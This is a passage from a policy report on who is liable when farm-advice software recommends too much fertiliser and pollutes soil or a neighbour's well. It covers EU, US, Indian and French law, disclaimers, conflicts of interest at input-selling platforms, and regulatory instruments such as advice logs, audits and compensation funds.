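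It is also uncertain whether bad advice makes the software defective, because the directive does not count information by itself as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that a newspaper was not liable as a producer for a health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A fertiliser app, by contrast, calculates a dose for a particular field. A court could reasonably treat a bad dose as a defect in the software, but none appears to have ruled on this yet.

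The Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 lets a public authority make the operator, here usually the farmer, prevent or repair damage to nature, water and land. The authority doesn't have to prove fault if the damage comes from pesticides or other dangerous substances. Ordinary urea probably isn't one of these, in which case the directive covers only damage to protected species and habitats, and only if the operator was at fault or negligent. Damage to land counts only if contamination creates a significant risk to human health, so a loss of soil carbon doesn't qualify. For pollution from many small sources, the authority must also link the damage to individual operators, which is the difficulty with the well.

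The European Union's *Soil Monitoring Law* (2025) puts its duties on governments. They have until 17 December 2028 to write it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Proposal for a directive on soil monitoring and resilience (soil monitoring law)*. They must take the first soil measurements by 17 December 2030, assess soil health a year later, and repeat both every six years. The law aims for healthy soil by 2050 but does not oblige any country to achieve it.

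On this schedule, the first comparison between two rounds will come around 2036. A country may skip a measurement in one round if it has good reason to expect no change larger than the measurement error. Carbon and acidity often change that slowly, so their measurements could be 12 years apart. Governments only have to sample enough points to describe large areas of similar soil, so the results won't show what an app did to one field.

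The law's rules on contaminated sites don't apply to the well either, because they cover pollution from point sources, such as a factory or leaking tank, not fertiliser spread over fields. The law's most useful part for an advisory system requires governments to give farmers easy access to "impartial and independent science-based advice". A government could hardly meet that requirement by offering only an app owned by a fertiliser company.

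Martin Häusling, a Green member of the European Parliament, complains that negotiators weakened an already weak proposal for the EU's Soil Monitoring Law. According to the law's preamble, too little is known about Europe's soils and the cost of restoring them to set firm targets now. The European Commission's *The Soil Monitoring Law is published in the EU Official Journal* (2025) presents the absence of new obligations for farmers as an advantage. Measuring first is reasonable, but for now the law gives farmers and software firms no new reason to protect the soil.

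### The United States and India

Most nitrate can leave American fields without a federal permit, because the Clean Water Act exempts farm run-off from rain and water returning from irrigation. Des Moines Water Works, a utility in Iowa, tried to get around this in 2015 by suing the districts that drain farmland upstream. Iowa's Supreme Court held in January 2017 that the districts were immune from claims for damages, and a federal judge dismissed the case that March. The federal nitrate standard for drinking water also doesn't apply to private wells.

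By contrast, a federal judge ruled in 2015 against Cow Palace, a large dairy in Washington State. The judge found that manure applied beyond what the crops could use was waste, not fertiliser, and that it could endanger people who drank the groundwater. The dairy's own nutrient plan and soil tests helped prove that it had applied too much. An advice log could also be used as evidence against a farmer, but it could help show that the farmer had followed a bad recommendation in good faith.

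An American farmer would find it hard to sue the software firm. State courts disagree about whether software is a product, and many don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as a smaller harvest. The farmer can then rely only on the contract.

In India, a farmer can count as a consumer despite running a business. In 2012, the Supreme Court allowed farmers to bring consumer claims over defective seed, and the Consumer Protection Act of 2019 includes people who buy goods or services to earn a living through self-employment. But the Act excludes free services, and India's public farm assistants are free. Consumer claims must normally begin within two years.

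Neighbours in India can ask the National Green Tribunal, a court for environmental cases, to order compensation and restoration. They normally have to apply within five years of when the cause of the claim first arose. The owner of the polluted well could easily miss both deadlines before anyone tests the water.

### What disclaimers do

Providers of farm advice usually try to exclude liability. The board that publishes Britain's RB209 nutrient guide accepts no liability for losses "howsoever caused (including that caused by negligence)". Bayer's platform, Climate FieldView, has for years carried a notice that its recommendations come from models and "do not guarantee results", and that farmers should consult an agronomist. In the terms it published for ChatGPT in late 2024, OpenAI tells users not to rely on its answers "as a substitute for professional advice".

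These warnings are accurate, but many farmers can't follow them. Most of the Kenyan farmers in the FarmerChat survey had nobody else to ask. A firm that promotes an app as the answer to a shortage of agronomists can't reasonably expect every user to consult an agronomist.

A neighbour whose well is polluted never accepted the app's terms, so a disclaimer in them generally can't block the neighbour's claim. The new Product Liability Directive also bars firms from using contracts to exclude liability under it. Disclaimers mainly weaken the claims of paying customers, including the farmers whose soil is at risk.

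### When the adviser also sells the inputs

On the illustrative field, the extra 50 kg of nitrogen brings the seller sales worth 250 kg of grain per hectare. It lowers the farmer's net return by only about 1%, so a seller could recommend too much for years without losing a customer. Even an honest seller may end up recommending the higher dose by testing two versions of an app and keeping the one with higher sales.

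France tried to remove this incentive for pesticides. The Académie d'agriculture's *L'avenir du conseil agricole en France* (2024) explains that a 2018 law separated sales from advice in order to reduce pesticide use and guarantee independent advice. From 2021, a firm that sold pesticides could no longer recommend a particular treatment to a farmer. Most farmers also had to get "strategic advice", a longer-term plan for protecting their crops, twice every five years. Those who didn't could lose the certificate that allowed them to use pesticides.

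Lobjoit and Zunino (2024) evaluated the system for the agriculture ministry in *Mission d'appui sur la réforme du conseil stratégique*. They found too few advisers and little demand from farmers, who mostly regarded strategic advice as paperwork. Many sellers still recommended treatments but no longer recorded the advice, so the ban had made some of it harder to trace. An outside adviser who came for one day every two or three years also seemed out of touch with the farm. They recommended letting sellers advise again, with safeguards against conflicts of interest and stricter checks by certification bodies.

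The evaluation shows that the separation worked badly in practice, but not that sellers give equally good advice. In 2021, David Wuepper and colleagues found that Swiss fruit growers advised by the public service were about 9% more likely to use preventive measures against a fruit fly. Growers who used private advisers, often linked to pesticide sales, were about 8% more likely to spray insecticide. The growers chose their own advisers, so other differences between the growers may explain part of these results.

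The French Parliament's *Loi n° 2025-794 du 11/08/25* (2025) now bars only pesticide manufacturers from giving advice, with exceptions for those that make only certain products, such as biological controls. Cooperatives and other sellers may advise again, but they must put the advice in writing and bill it separately. Strategic advice is now optional.

Supporters of the change argued that the separation had left farmers without help. In *Amendement n° CD391*, de Pélichy, Taupiac and colleagues (2025) wrote that firms had stopped advising and kept only the sales. The bill's presenter in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, said that farmers preferred to get advice from cooperatives, and that manufacturers should stay excluded to limit conflicts of interest. Opponents replied in a later Sénat (upper house) bill that the law once again mixes selling pesticides with giving technical advice.

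The government then drafted safeguards in the Ministère de l’agriculture's *Décret relatif à la prévention des conflits d'intérêts*. Under the draft, people who give strategic advice inside a selling firm may not work in sales, and their pay may not depend on pesticide sales. Small firms are exempt from the first rule but not the second. A consultation in June 2026 drew 37 responses, including eight requests for stronger measures. Three of the eight included the objection that firms could still fund the advice from sales, which would undercut independent advisers. The ministry replied in the Direction générale de l’alimentation's *Participation du public* that the safeguards are meant to keep advice objective, not to protect competition.

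That answer is incomplete, because independent advice will disappear if sellers can offer theirs almost free. The law requires a separate bill but sets no minimum price. The Ministère de l'agriculture also recorded two comments that the safeguards should cover all advice, not only strategic advice. This is the strongest objection, since day-to-day recommendations are the ones that sell products.

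The 2025 law applies to any individual pesticide recommendation made to a user, and its definition isn't limited to human advisers. It may therefore cover an app that tells a farmer what to spray on a particular field, which would be a problem if a pesticide manufacturer owned the app. The rules don't cover fertiliser, so they wouldn't apply to the app whose advice led to the polluted well.

Many of the largest farm platforms belong to companies that sell inputs. Bayer owns Climate FieldView, Syngenta has Cropwise, BASF has xarvio, and the fertiliser company Yara offers Atfarm. These owners provide field data, trial results and development money that an independent start-up may lack, but they also have a reason to recommend more of what they sell. No published study appears to have compared the platforms' recommendations with those of independent tools on the same fields.

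An auditor could run such a test fairly easily by sending several platforms the same 200 field descriptions and comparing the doses they recommend, the brands they name and how often they advise doing nothing. How a platform charges also matters. BASF has offered German farmers a fixed price per hectare for keeping a crop healthy, with xarvio planning the sprays. If the seller bears the cost of each extra spray, it has a reason to spray less, although it still has no direct reason to protect the soil.

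### Comparing the instruments

Regulators and buyers can also use measures that don't depend on winning a lawsuit:

| Instrument | Harm it can reach | Main weakness | Cost to small providers and farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice logs kept for 20 years | Any harm that somebody later measures | Doesn't prevent the harm | Low for storage, higher if farmers must enter data by hand |
| Disclosure of objective and horizon | Harms the system leaves out | Farmers may not read it | Very low |
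| Independent audit | Excess doses, bias towards the owner's products, simulator errors | Misses harms that no model includes | High for small providers |
| Certified advisers | Plainly wrong advice, risky sprays | May approve harmful local habits | High where advisers are scarce |
| Public procurement terms | Any harm the contract covers | Reaches only systems that governments buy | Moderate, but strict liability terms can exclude small firms |
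| Payment for soil outcomes | Carbon loss, nitrogen surplus, bare ground | Expensive or slow to verify | Farmers gain income, but measurement costs more per hectare on small farms |

Logs should come first because the other instruments work better with them. Keeping them for 20 years would cover ten years of advice and another ten for the damage to reach a well. Storage is cheap, since if a million farmers each receive 40 recommendations a year and each record takes up 10 kilobytes, 20 years of records fill about 8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. The log should contain the full recommendation and the data behind it, because the model may no longer exist by the time somebody wants to rerun it.

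Many start-ups will also have closed by then, so each should deposit a copy of its records with a public archive. Farmers may reasonably worry that regulators or buyers of their land will use the records against them. The archive could give each farmer a copy of their own records, publish only district averages, and release individual records only with the farmer's consent or a court order. California already makes many growers in its Central Valley report how much nitrogen they apply and how much the harvest removes, so such reporting is practical on a large scale.

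Disclosure can fit on one screen:

> This app recommends the nitrogen rate with the highest expected profit this season. It does not count nitrate leaching, soil acidity or soil carbon. Our parent company sells nitrogen fertiliser. We have tested the advice on real fields for one season.

This would be useful to agronomists and buyers. Most farmers would probably ignore it after a while, but a competitor or journalist would not.

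An audit can use the tests already described for simulators and optimisers, along with the comparison of doses across platforms. Its cost is roughly fixed, so small providers pay more per farmer. If an audit costs $50,000, a firm with a thousand farmers pays $50 for each, while a firm with a million pays five cents. A public agency could reduce the cost by maintaining a shared set of test fields and simulators. The agency should also choose the auditor, because a firm that picks its own will probably prefer a lenient one.

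Certifying advisers is less promising for slow harms. France's experience shows that a duty to consult an adviser fails when there are too few advisers. According to one public comment published by the Ministère de l'agriculture, farmers also rarely agree to pay for technical advice. Advisers' training would also have to cover nitrogen surplus, acidity and rotation.

Governments have the most influence when they buy or fund an assistant, as Indian states do. They can require logs, disclosure, access for auditors and soil sampling on a random set of farms before the first farmer receives advice. They can also keep the right to change the objective or withdraw the advice. The contract shouldn't make a small supplier liable for a whole district's groundwater, because no sensible small firm would sign it. It could limit the firm's liability to, for example, two years' fees, with the state responsible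 for the rest.

Payments work best for results people can measure soon. A programme could hold back a fifth of the software firm's fee until the three-year average nitrogen surplus on its farms is below an agreed level, and give farmers a share of the saving. Some farmers might then report less fertiliser than they used, so the programme should compare their reports with sales records. Carbon payments need much more sampling, and small farms can easily miss out on them, as they did in the carbon-farming simulation.

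None of these instruments compensates the neighbour quickly. A fund could pay before anyone establishes who caused the pollution. France already has one for victims of pesticides, and claims on it have seen an unprecedented rise, according to the opponents' bill in the Sénat. For nitrate, a levy of one cent per kilogram of nitrogen would raise about $2.20 per hectare on the wheat field, or $220,000 a year from 100,000 hectares. That could pay for testing and treating many household wells, but so small a levy would hardly change how much fertiliser farmers use.

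For the polluted well, the fund would first pay for a filter or a new water supply, then look for the responsible party. If the archive showed that the app had recommended too much nitrogen across the district, the fund could recover the money from the software firm. If the app had recommended 217 kg and the farmer had spread 267, the farmer should pay. If the state had known about the rising nitrate for years without tightening its rules, it should pay part of the cost.
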